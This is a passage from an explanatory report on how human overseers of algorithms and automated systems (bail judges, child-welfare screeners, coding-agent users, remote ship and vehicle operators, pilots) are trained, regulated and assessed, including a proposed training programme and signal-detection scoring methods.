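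The better and weaker judges used the facts behind the score in almost the same way, but differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have, such as the details of the charge and notes from the officer who prepared the case. The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, both weak predictors of misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose files listed an aggravating factor that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a witness.

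The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After they heard the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

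These explanations are more tentative than the main result. The researchers could not measure each judge precisely, so the "better" group includes any judge with more than a 10% chance of outperforming the algorithm. They sensibly suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when setting bail, but they did not test whether this training helps.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

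Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has searched the county's records and shown staff a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

The county later discovered a fault that had affected some of the scores. Database searches had wrongly returned zeros for certain facts, so the tool had treated some families as if those facts did not apply to them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

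They had a good chance of noticing because they had heard the call and could open the family's records themselves. If the tool had counted an earlier referral as zero, for example, the worker could still read about it.

The result has limits because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and even a correct score is only an estimate of risk. Workers may also have good reasons to disregard a correct score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

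The screeners seem to have done much better than the judges, but they only had to notice when a score did not fit the facts, while a judge in the bail study had to predict people's behaviour better than a working algorithm to look good. Most oversight operators have a job more like the screener's, so the bail study is weak evidence that they are useless. It does give good reason to doubt professionals who think they can generally improve on a system's ordinary predictions.

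### Why an override rate does not measure skill

The better and weaker groups of bail judges had similar override rates, so the rate alone did not show which judges were better. Other research that Angelova and colleagues cite is mixed on whether frequent overriding is a sign of poor judgment. Hiring managers who often overruled recommendations ended up with worse staff. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

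Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake when they can point to an algorithm's advice to release someone.

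Elections can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail a high-risk defendant just before the vote. They soon went back to their old habits. Misconduct hardly changed, but anyone judging their performance by override rate would have seen a sudden improvement or decline, depending on whether they considered fewer overrides good or bad.

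A low rate of correct overrides does not prove poor judgement either, because the override formula can favour stepping in even when the system is probably right.

Employers need to know what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way, but in many jobs this information is missing. A company does not see how a rejected applicant would have performed. A test driver who brakes for a pedestrian cannot tell from the road alone whether the car was about to brake. Outcomes also tend to be missing for one kind of decision more than the other. Judges may hear about the people they wrongly release but not about those they wrongly jail, which could easily teach them to be too harsh.

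### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Records of people supervising AI agents are newer and much larger. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, requests approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users' habits change with experience.

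According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

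In Baum and Laux's terms, these users are moving from approval to correction. Some have probably learned to watch for real problems instead of clicking through every request. But interruptions would rise even if nobody had become better at spotting errors, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad step by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. People who disliked the agent's work may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's 2026 reprint of the study includes Anthropic's caution that some users may simply be adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

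Approval records are just as hard to interpret. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), an essay on Anthropic data, reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single command. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers blame "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

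This is plausible, but a high approval rate does not prove it. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests, but so would a reviewer who rejected 3% at random without reading them. The second reviewer would let through about 97% of the bad requests. To tell the two apart, someone has to check which requests were bad.

The essay reports that users were more willing to reject a plan for a whole task than a single command. One likely reason is that a plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, which the user knows better than the agent does. A single command may look harmless unless the reviewer knows what comes before and after it. If this is right, people learning to supervise agents should spend more of their effort on reviewing plans. But users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the difference does not show that they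 catch more errors when reviewing plans.

### Tutors who could not see their effect

Records like these contain no reasons. To learn why operators act as they do, researchers have to ask them or watch them work.

Faas and colleagues studied eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. Over three months, a researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave them four questionnaires. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". Their main complaint was that they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the semester it did not, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students.

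The tutors also did not know exactly what to enforce. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. The tutors wanted a shared standard, partly to be fair to students. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can provide one, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. Training cannot provide one either, because if an instructor has no agreed answer to whether a hint gives away too much, each trainee will go by their own opinion.

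In week nine, the researchers changed the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback and gave the tutors new tools to filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and receive comments on their reviews. Seven of the eight tutors then reported a greater sense of mastery, and the eighth reported no change. This is encouraging, but the tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, and they may have felt more competent without finding more errors. It is also hard to say which changes helped, because several were made at once.

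### Graders who did the work again

In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that marked student tests. They worked in four groups, two from psychology and two from computer science. Each person had 20 minutes to check the marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most of the graders began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this unworkable. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one said. Another knew the task was to oversee the AI but fell back into old grading habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam.

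Afterwards, the graders proposed checking only the cases where a mistake was most likely or would matter most. These included answers given no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and the work of students who had narrowly failed. They wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses so that they could choose which cases to check. Some also left the "accept" button out of their own designs, because having one beside every answer encourages people to grade every answer.

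Expertise in a task does not by itself prepare someone to oversee it, so even good graders need training in how to sample. The researchers analysed what people said and designed, so the study does not show that the graders' proposed method finds more errors. Checking only suspicious answers would miss mistakes that look ordinary, so it would be sensible to check a few answers chosen at random as well.

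### Operators of uncrewed ships

For the doctoral thesis *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) interviewed 11 people about supervising an uncrewed ship from a control room. Seven had operated such vessels, and the other four knew the technology from developing, testing or certifying it. Lynch described a ship surveying a stretch of coast and asked the interviewees what they would look at, what they would do and which experiences they would draw on.

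The operators missed being able to feel the ship. On board, a sailor notices vibration, engine noise and the motion of the waves without trying, but an operator in a control room has to get all of this from numbers and cameras. Judging speed and distance through a camera also takes practice. One operator described a video that showed the boat rolling far too much for the forecast swell of 0.1 metres, although the camera could not give the exact height of the waves.

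Another operator had worked in waters where fishermen used canoes that had no tracking transmitter or radar reflector and looked much like the white tops of waves. Anyone relying on the usual instruments would have thought the sea was empty. Such local knowledge seems easy to teach, and operators need it on their first day in a new area.

In the interviews, one participant described an alarm that sounds so often that people are "lulled into" assuming it means nothing, and nobody checks whether the hatch is open. Lynch recommends training operators to recognise when the automation is behaving unexpectedly and to weigh the risks before they take control.

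These accounts are useful mainly as a list of things that can go wrong. The job is so new that most of the operators had only a few hundred hours of experience. They were also discussing an imagined voyage, and people may describe careful checks that they would skip on a dull night shift.

### How pilots prefer to learn

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. For *Pilot Perception Of Automation Use*, Leadens (2020) recruited pilots through two online networks and analysed answers from 121 who flew for US airlines. These pilots ranked six ways of learning an aircraft's automatic systems, with 1 as the most effective.

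| Training method | Average rank, all pilots | Average rank, pilots aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Individual simulator time | 2.40 | 2.93 |
| Classroom questions and answers | 2.89 | 1.86 |
| Video demonstrations | 3.31 | 2.93 |
| Computer-based modules | 3.83 | 3.97 |
| Virtual reality and games | 3.85 | 5.28 |
| Reading manuals | 4.63 | 4.03 |

The preference for simulators fits the experimental evidence that people need to practise with a system and its failures, but it is only a preference. The survey included only 15 pilots aged 55 or over, and those who answer surveys on pilot forums may not be typical.

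Leadens also reports that younger pilots trusted automation more. This finding is based partly on questions about whether pilots immediately understood why the automation had failed or changed mode. Their answers measure confidence in their own knowledge more than trust in the automation. That confidence may not reflect what they actually understand, since many pilots in the study by Mauro and colleagues were unaware of how much they did not understand.

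In a 2013 Boeing survey summarised by Leadens, 61% of pilots had repeatedly struggled to complete tasks with the flight management system in their first six months on a new aircraft. Only 25% said they had been adequately prepared to use it. Another 62% needed between three and twelve months of airline flying to become comfortable with it, so much of the training took place on flights with passengers rather than in courses.

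### Skills that appear in both kinds of evidence

Records and interviews each tend to leave out what the other includes. In the grading workshops, one person checked answers that had received full marks because this seemed efficient, and felt bad about lowering students' grades. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed it more. A log of their corrections would show one lowering marks and the other raising them, and a manager might conclude that they disagreed about the AI. The interviews show that they were looking for different errors, but not which of them found more.

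A skill that appears in both kinds of evidence therefore deserves more weight. The clearest example is using information that the system lacks. The better judges did this, the screeners could check the records behind a faulty score, and the ship operators looked at the camera when they doubted the forecast.

But the weaker judges also used extra information, and it made their decisions worse. Trainees therefore need to learn which facts are worth adding, as well as how to look beyond the algorithm. For example, a video of a rolling ship is direct evidence about the sea, but a missing telephone number is a poor clue to whether someone will commit a crime. When the decision is a prediction about a person, instructors should teach from data on what has predicted the outcome, because an experienced colleague's hunch may be no better than the trainee's.

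Operators also have to avoid giving recent events too much weight when they judge the current case. The weaker judges became stricter after one terrible case that had nothing to do with the next defendant. The ship operators' colleagues became less careful and ignored an alarm because it had been false many times.

Experience alone does not seem to teach these skills reliably. More experienced judges were no better, and only one tutor's sense of mastery clearly grew between the fifth and ninth weeks, before the researchers changed the system. In both jobs, people rarely learned whether they had been right, whereas a pilot who enters the wrong altitude usually finds out within minutes.

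Training can supply some of the missing feedback. Judges, for example, could practise on old cases by deciding whom they would release and then learning what happened. They could learn this only for defendants whom the original judge released, so the exercise would work best with cases from the most lenient judges, who released nearly everyone.

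## What the rules require and how a training programme can be built

Employers decide most of what oversight operators learn, because laws that require training usually don't specify its content. The laws differ in whether operators must show that they can do the job.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) recently weakened one of the AI Act's three main provisions on operators' knowledge, citing the burden on smaller companies. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI-literate. Since 27 July 2026, organisations only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Giving staff a short text to read might now be enough to comply, even if the text has as little proven benefit as the one Puppart and Aru tested.

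The other two provisions cover high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 is mainly about design and requires developers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and override it. The text on the European Commission's website adds that these people must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong recommendations after learning about the problem.

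The duty to train comes from Article 26(2), which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article does not define "necessary" or require a test.

Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there under the old rules until its design changes significantly. Neither article applies directly to AI safety components in cars, ships or aircraft, and the 2026 regulation added machinery to this group. Training for remote assistants of driverless cars therefore depends mainly on vehicle law.

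### Rules for vehicles, ships and airlines

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some take effect later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The testing rules, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require test drivers and remote drivers to have a state permit and a largely clean driving record. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and the company's own certification for each type of request.

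Germany requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor". The traffic law published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz defines this as the person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. Under the transport ministry's regulation on driverless vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022, as amended in May 2026), the supervisor must have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, but may use helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade.

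For ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a voluntary code that took effect on 1 July 2026. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) says it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. A mandatory version should follow on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

Airlines have gone furthest towards competency-based training. EU aviation rules let them replace the traditional cycle of checks with "evidence-based training", in which pilots complete at least six simulator modules over three years. Instructors grade nine competencies, including controlling the flight path with automation and by hand.

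| Rule and person covered | Required knowledge | Required training | Who certifies | Must the person demonstrate competence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4: staff who work with AI | AI literacy suited to their work | Supporting measures | Nobody | No |
| AI Act, Article 14: overseers of high-risk AI | Limits, automation bias, interpretation, overrides | None directly | Nobody | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(2): the same overseers | "Necessary" competence | "Necessary" training | The employer chooses the person | No test specified |
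| California: test driver | The system's abilities and limits | Company course with practice on hazards | State permit | No test specified |
| California: remote driver | The system, tools and escalation | Basic course, then training for each task | State permit, then company for each task | Yes, to the company |
| California: remote assistant | The system, tools and escalation | Basic course, then training for each request type | Company | Yes, to the company |
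| IMO code: remote ship operator | Seafaring, the ship and the control centre | Seafarer's training, remote operations, drills | National authority for the seafaring qualification | Yes |
| Germany: technical supervisor | Engineering and the vehicle | Manufacturer's course | Authority checks qualifications when it approves the operating area | Must pass the course, no practical test specified |
| Germany: supervisor's helper | Transport work, the vehicle and major changes to it | Manufacturer's course at least once a year | Supervisor records success | Yes, with simulated faults |
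| EU airlines: pilot in evidence-based training | Nine competencies | Simulator modules over three years | Aviation authority licenses pilots and approves the programme | Yes, repeatedly |

The German rules require helpers, but not supervisors, to retrain every year and pass a practical test on simulated faults, although both may handle the same emergency.

California's rules on remote assistants do not require retraining. A company must tell the DMV within ten business days if it materially changes its course, but it doesn't have to change the course when it changes the software. By contrast, a company testing without a driver must review its training for police and firefighters at least once a year and update it after incidents. Applying the same duty to the training of remote assistants would make at least as much sense.

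### A proposed programme for remote assistants

This proposed programme combines these rules with the evidence from accidents, experiments and work. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for assistants who advise driverless vehicles but do not drive them, because remote driving needs separate practice and, in California, a separate permit. The main example is the delivery vehicle with six states.

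### Step 1: analyse the task

Course designers first have to find out which decisions assistants make. There is a precedent in shipping, where the European Maritime Safety Agency's *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* used 38 task analyses to define four core tasks (monitoring, direct control, emergency response and planning), five roles and 18 training modules.

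In the first exercise, designers and experienced assistants review recordings of 200 past requests. For each request, they write down what the assistant had to notice, how much time there was and what a wrong answer could have caused.

A random sample of requests will probably miss rare but dangerous ones. If one request in 2,000 concerns a stopped school bus, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 200 contains none. Designers therefore need to add cases from incident and near-miss reports, much as airlines use accident and flight data to choose what pilots practise. The shipping study is a precedent for this method, but it does not show that the resulting courses produce better operators.

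### Step 2: write observable objectives

A training objective is better if it describes behaviour an instructor can observe, such as "when the vehicle has stopped, names its state and says what Resume will do before pressing anything". "Understands the front sensor" is a poor objective because an instructor cannot observe understanding.

Two instructors test an objective by watching the same recording separately and deciding whether the trainee met it. If they disagree, they rewrite the objective. The Austin prompt about a school bus with "active signals" would need this test, because many school buses flash amber lights before they stop and red ones once they have stopped. The company has to decide whether amber counts as active before it can teach the answer. The tutors Faas and colleagues studied had no such agreed standard.

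Objectives based on actions also avoid relying on trainees' opinions of themselves, which misled many of the pilots Mauro and colleagues surveyed.

### Step 3: teach the states

The instructor freezes the simulator on two screens that both show "Stopped". One vehicle is yielding to a woman at the kerb. The other was also yielding when mud covered its front sensor. The trainee must find each vehicle's state, explain the cause, and predict what the vehicle will do if nobody acts and if someone selects Resume. The instructor then restarts the simulation so the trainee can check the predictions.

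This exercise links each fact about the vehicle to a command, as Kieras and Bovair's diagram did for their switch panel. Morris found no clear benefit from lessons on principles, so the explanation of the sensors should be short and trainees should spend most of their time on prediction.

### Step 4: practise override decisions

A remote assistant can answer a request, keep watching before deciding, stop the vehicle or pass the problem to someone else. California requires remote assistants to be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop "in its current travel path". Assistants should practise this command on a quiet street and on an expressway, where a stopped vehicle may be in more danger than a moving one.

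In the main exercise, trainees watch 40 short clips and choose an action for each within a time limit. The clips come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as whether a bus's stop arm is out or folded. In many clips the vehicle's plan is right, so trainees also practise not overriding it. After each clip, they learn the correct action and what the wrong one would have caused.

The company also has to teach a default for unclear cases. If an assistant cannot tell whether a bus's red lights are flashing, the vehicle should stay where it is, because a short wait does far less harm than wrongly answering "No".

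Experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that the feedback is essential. The costs come from decision theory, and nobody appears to have tested whether practising with them improves real overrides.

### Step 5: rehearse failures of each function

Trainees should meet at least one failure of every function they rely on, because practice with one kind of failure did not carry over to another in Bahner's experiment. A simulated shift could include these failures:

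| Function | What goes wrong | How the trainee can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A cyclist is missing from the 3D picture | The camera video shows the cyclist |
| Prediction | The vehicle starts moving as a pedestrian steps off the kerb | The pedestrian's movement on the video |
| Path planning | The proposed path enters a closed lane | Cones on the video |
| Requests for help | The question concerns a parked van, but a police officer is signalling the vehicle to stop | The rest of the scene |
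| Video link | The picture freezes | The time stamp stops |
| Response to advice | The software rejects a command to pull over | The vehicle keeps moving |

Germany's practical test for supervisors' assistants is the closest legal equivalent. The experimental evidence comes from students tested on the day they trained, so it is unclear how often a working assistant would need to repeat the exercise.

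Trainees can also learn to override too readily if the simulator presents errors too often. In the earlier example of a jump in the planned path, the jump meant an error only 1.8% of the time when one action in 1,000 was wrong. If a quarter of the actions in training are errors, the same jump means an error 86% of the time. Trainees who learned to override at every jump would nearly always be wrong to do so on the road.

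Matching the real failure rate is not practical either. An assistant who handles 100 requests a shift, with one error per 1,000, would need about ten simulated shifts to see one failure. A reasonable compromise is to run short drills with many failures, tell trainees that the rate is artificial, and give them the real rate for each function if the company knows it. Trainees should then do a longer simulated session in which nearly everything goes right. Instructors should count both false overrides and missed errors in the drills and the longer session.

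### Step 6: practise recording and escalation

In one exercise, a simulated vehicle has stopped outside a burning building and a firefighter calls to have it moved. The trainee has to find the right vehicle, follow the firefighter's instructions and hand a waiting request to a colleague. The drill can use the deadlines in California's permit rules for driverless testing. Since 1 July 2026, companies testing cars and other light vehicles have had to ensure that staff who know the vehicle's situation answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. The companies must also direct their vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official emergency message.

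After the session, the trainee writes down what the screen showed, what they checked and why they acted, then compares this account with a recording. The comparison guards against the false memories that Mosier and colleagues found in pilots.

Trainees should also practise the German procedure for a vehicle in a minimal risk condition. Before letting it drive on, the supervisor must find out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result. This prevents the supervisor from clearing a fault merely to get the vehicle moving. If the vehicle endangers traffic, the supervisor has it removed first and investigates afterwards using stored data. The procedure is a sensible precaution, but no trial has shown that practice in keeping records leads to better decisions.

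### Step 7: work supervised shifts

During the first live shifts, the trainee and a qualified assistant answer each request separately, and only the qualified assistant's answer goes to the vehicle. They discuss any difference once the request is over.

Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2023) has a similar arrangement for ships, with close supervision by qualified operators and a training record book. California's system of certification by request type also suits this step. A trainee could start answering questions about parked vans unsupervised while still being supervised on questions about school buses.

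Each shift should begin with a handover. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) recommends giving remote operators enough time to understand the situation before they take responsibility for a watch. An assistant joining a pool could use that time to read about road closures, severe weather and recent software faults.

Live work cannot replace the earlier exercises. At 100 requests a shift, a trainee handles 2,000 requests in 20 shifts. If one request in 2,000 concerns a stopped school bus, more than a third of trainees will finish those 20 shifts without seeing one. The studies of bail judges and airline pilots also suggest that people learn little from experience without feedback.

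### Step 8: retrain after software changes

Before each update, developers should tell trainers what will change for assistants. A change that affects nothing assistants see or do needs only a note. If an update changes a state, a command or the reasons for a request, assistants should complete a short exercise before their next shift. A new function needs its own failure rehearsal, as described in step 5.

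For the exercise, the trainer chooses ten recorded scenes, asks assistants to predict what the new version will do in each, and then shows them the old and new versions side by side. If testing has found scenes in which the new version does worse, the trainer should include some of them, because an update can improve average performance and still create new errors.

If a company has 300 assistants and the exercise takes 20 minutes, each update requires 100 hours of work. Weekly updates add up to about 5,200 hours a year, or roughly three full-time jobs. This seems a modest amount of work for a large fleet, though a small company might prefer to update less often.

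A company can enforce the rule by suspending an assistant's certification for the affected type of request until the exercise is complete. California already requires companies to keep a current list of the requests each assistant can handle. German helpers learn about major changes in their yearly course, but this could leave them working with an outdated mental model for up to a year. Germany's vehicle authority has to approve changes to a driverless vehicle before they are used, so it could ask for the retraining plan at the same time.

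The case for this step is based mostly on reasoning. The main training experiments did not follow people through an update, so the best length and timing are unknown.

### Domain expertise and oversight expertise

Regulators differ on what an operator should already know. The IMO recommends that remote operators meet the international training standard for seafarers. In the UK, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* also builds on existing qualifications, and the agency's *RO Role Descriptor* assumes that trainees already hold a seafaring certificate. Germany requires technical supervisors to have a technical education, while California accepts anyone with a driving licence.

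Domain expertise, such as knowing that local canoes may not show up on radar, helps an operator recognise an error. But it doesn't teach people where to look when they cannot check everything, as the graders in the oversight workshops found.

A remote assistant most needs to know traffic law and how people behave on the road. A driving licence is weak evidence of that knowledge, because California's rule does not restrict where it was issued, and an assistant who learned to drive abroad may never have seen a school bus with stop arms. A company should therefore test assistants on the law in every city they serve. Germany's engineering requirement suits someone who investigates why a vehicle stopped better than someone who decides whether it can pass a school bus.

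Operators can also lose domain skills once oversight becomes their whole job. The IMO code lets national authorities count remote work as equivalent to time at sea when operators renew their certificates. This is convenient for the control centre, but an operator could keep a seafaring certificate for years without going to sea. Occasional voyages, or ride-alongs for vehicle assistants, would be a reasonable precaution.

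### Staffing, time and working controls

Training can do little to shorten the wait when many vehicles ask for help at once. Suppose a power cut makes 800 vehicles ask at the same time, and 70 assistants need 30 seconds for each request. The last vehicle would wait six minutes for an answer. If training made every answer 10% faster, the wait would still be nearly five and a half minutes, and assistants might achieve that speed by checking less. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to three minutes. Changing the software so that fewer vehicles ask for help would also shorten it.

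California requires companies to describe how they decide the number of remote assistants on duty, but its rules on assistants set no minimum. Companies must also explain how they will limit fatigue among remote drivers. The section on remote assistants has no such requirement, although tired assistants can make serious mistakes too. The IMO code is better on this point because it recommends having enough staff to avoid fatigue and arranging watch duties to keep people attentive.

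Operators also need controls that work. The IMO code recommends that the means of overriding a ship's navigation system be simple, immediate and independent of that system. If an assistant's stop command passes through the faulty software, the vehicle may not stop even when the assistant does everything the course taught.

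## How an operator's competence can be assessed

Rules that require competent operators mostly leave the choice of test to the employer. The company that runs the delivery vehicle could use at least six kinds of test, and each measures something different.

| Test | Example | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | "What does Resume do after a sensor fault?" | Recall of facts and rules | Whether the operator uses them at work |
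| Frozen simulation | The screens go blank and the operator names the vehicle's state | Awareness of the system state | Whether the operator would act correctly |
| Takeover | The vehicle needs help and the operator takes control | Speed and quality of the response | Whether the operator would have noticed the problem unprompted |
| Evidence checked | A log of what the operator looked at before answering | Thoroughness | Whether the operator took it in |
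| Seeded failures | A cyclist is missing from the 3D picture | Errors caught | Kinds of failure outside the test |
| Recorded reasons | The operator explains a decision to press Resume | Quality of judgement | Checks that the operator only imagines having made |

Knowledge questions take few resources to use, and a wrong answer is a clear warning. A correct answer is much weaker evidence of competence, because people don't always apply what they know, as Sarter and Woods found with pilots. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about people who use language models, who may know that the models invent facts and still not catch an invented fact under time pressure.

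In a freeze test, the simulator stops at a moment the operator cannot predict. The operator then says what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, which are Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 measures and found the strongest support for SAGAT, the best-known freeze test. SAGAT detected differences that researchers had expected, such as those between experts and novices, in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The best-known method of asking questions while the task continues did so in only 64%. Freeze tests require a simulator, because an examiner cannot freeze real traffic.

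Asking operators how aware they felt is easier than running a freeze test, but Moens and colleagues report that these ratings usually don't match the test scores and may reflect confidence instead. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust questionnaires don't show whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

A takeover test needs separate scores for time and quality, because an operator can take control within two seconds and then hit a fence. Quality includes whether the operator chose a suitable command and how close the vehicle came to other road users. Peh and colleagues record how long candidates take but leave it out of the score, since someone who forwards an AI's answer without reading it will always be fastest.

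Logs of what operators check are useful but incomplete evidence of competence. In Bahner's experiment, some students opened every relevant reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Operators' recorded reasons for their decisions can help an examiner tell a sound decision from a lucky one, provided the examiner compares those reasons with a recording of the screen.

### Catching failures and leaving correct actions alone

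Seeded failures give the most direct evidence of whether an operator catches errors. The test also has to include correct actions, because an operator who overrides everything will catch every failure. The detection rate is the share of failures the operator overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct actions the operator overrides.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
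| False override rate | 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.12 | 1.90 |
| Response criterion | 0.22 | −0.70 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory. It assumes that every action gives the operator some evidence that something is wrong. Failures give more evidence on average than correct actions do, but the two ranges overlap. The operator overrides when the evidence exceeds a certain level, called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average evidence from failures and the average from correct actions, in standard deviations:

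d' = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Operator A's sensitivity is therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The criterion is minus half the sum of the two z values. A positive criterion means the operator needs stronger evidence before stepping in, and a negative one means weaker evidence is enough.

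Operator B catches more failures than operator A because B overrides on weaker evidence, but B is slightly worse at telling failures from correct actions. A would catch about 97% of failures if A acted on weak enough evidence to override 40% of correct actions, and B would catch about 73% if B required enough evidence to override only 10% of them.

A higher d' doesn't make A the better choice for every job. Take the earlier costs of 50 units for a missed failure and 2 for a false override, and assume that overrides always work. The total cost per 1,000 actions then depends on how often the system fails:

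| Failures per 1,000 actions | Nobody intervenes | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 210 | 802 |
| 10 | 500 | 298 | 817 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,180 | 970 |

B is preferable to A only when failures are common. When they are very rare, both operators do more harm through false overrides than they prevent by catching failures. More harmful failures would also favour B. At one failure per 1,000 actions, B becomes preferable once a missed failure does about 2,000 times as much harm as a false override.

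The comparison of sensitivity also rests on the assumption that the evidence varies as much among failures as among correct actions. Some failures are obvious and others subtle, so the evidence may well vary more among failures. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, examined this with 31 airport screeners. In part of the test, they told the screeners to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The analysis excluded ten screeners who barely changed how many bags they rejected.

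The other 21 found more of the prohibited items they knew from training, 90% instead of 79%, but their false alarms rose from 9% to 25%. Their average d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if the same people had become worse at the job. An alternative measure that allows for more variation among threats hardly changed, at 2.03 and 2.08:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) − s × z(false override rate)]

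In this formula, s is the spread of evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with a threat. Sterchi and colleagues set it at 0.6. With that value, Operator A would score 1.95 and Operator B 2.18, so B would discriminate better. Nobody has measured s for the delivery vehicle, but an examiner could estimate it by asking operators how confident they are in each decision. Until someone does, reporting both rates is safer than ranking operators by d' alone.

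### How many seeded failures a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that an operator catches at least 90% of failures, a company needs to test the operator on 29 seeded failures with no misses. An operator who catches exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9^29). With 28 failures the chance is 5.2%, which is just over the 5% limit. If the company allows one miss, it needs 46 failures, which gives the same operator a 4.8% chance of passing.

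NASA uses this standard for people who look for cracks in critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one approved test with at least 29 flawed specimens. The test also includes unflawed specimens, because otherwise an inspector who called everything flawed would get a perfect score. To show with the same confidence that an inspector's false-call rate is below 1%, a simple pass-or-fail test would need 299 unflawed specimens and no false calls. Inspectors who qualify through individual tests must retake them periodically, according to a NASA briefing by Prosser (2023).

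Many good operators would fail the 29-failure test. Someone who catches 95% of failures on average has only a 23% chance of passing, and even someone who catches 99% fails a quarter of the time. Allowing one miss in 46 failures raises the 95% operator's chance of passing to 32%. Unlimited retakes would let weaker operators pass by luck. An operator who catches only 90% has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the company should fix the number of attempts beforehand.

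The test also does not assess false overrides unless the examiner sets a limit for them. Operator B would pass nearly one time in four and Operator A would almost never pass, although A is the better choice in two of the three cases in the cost table.

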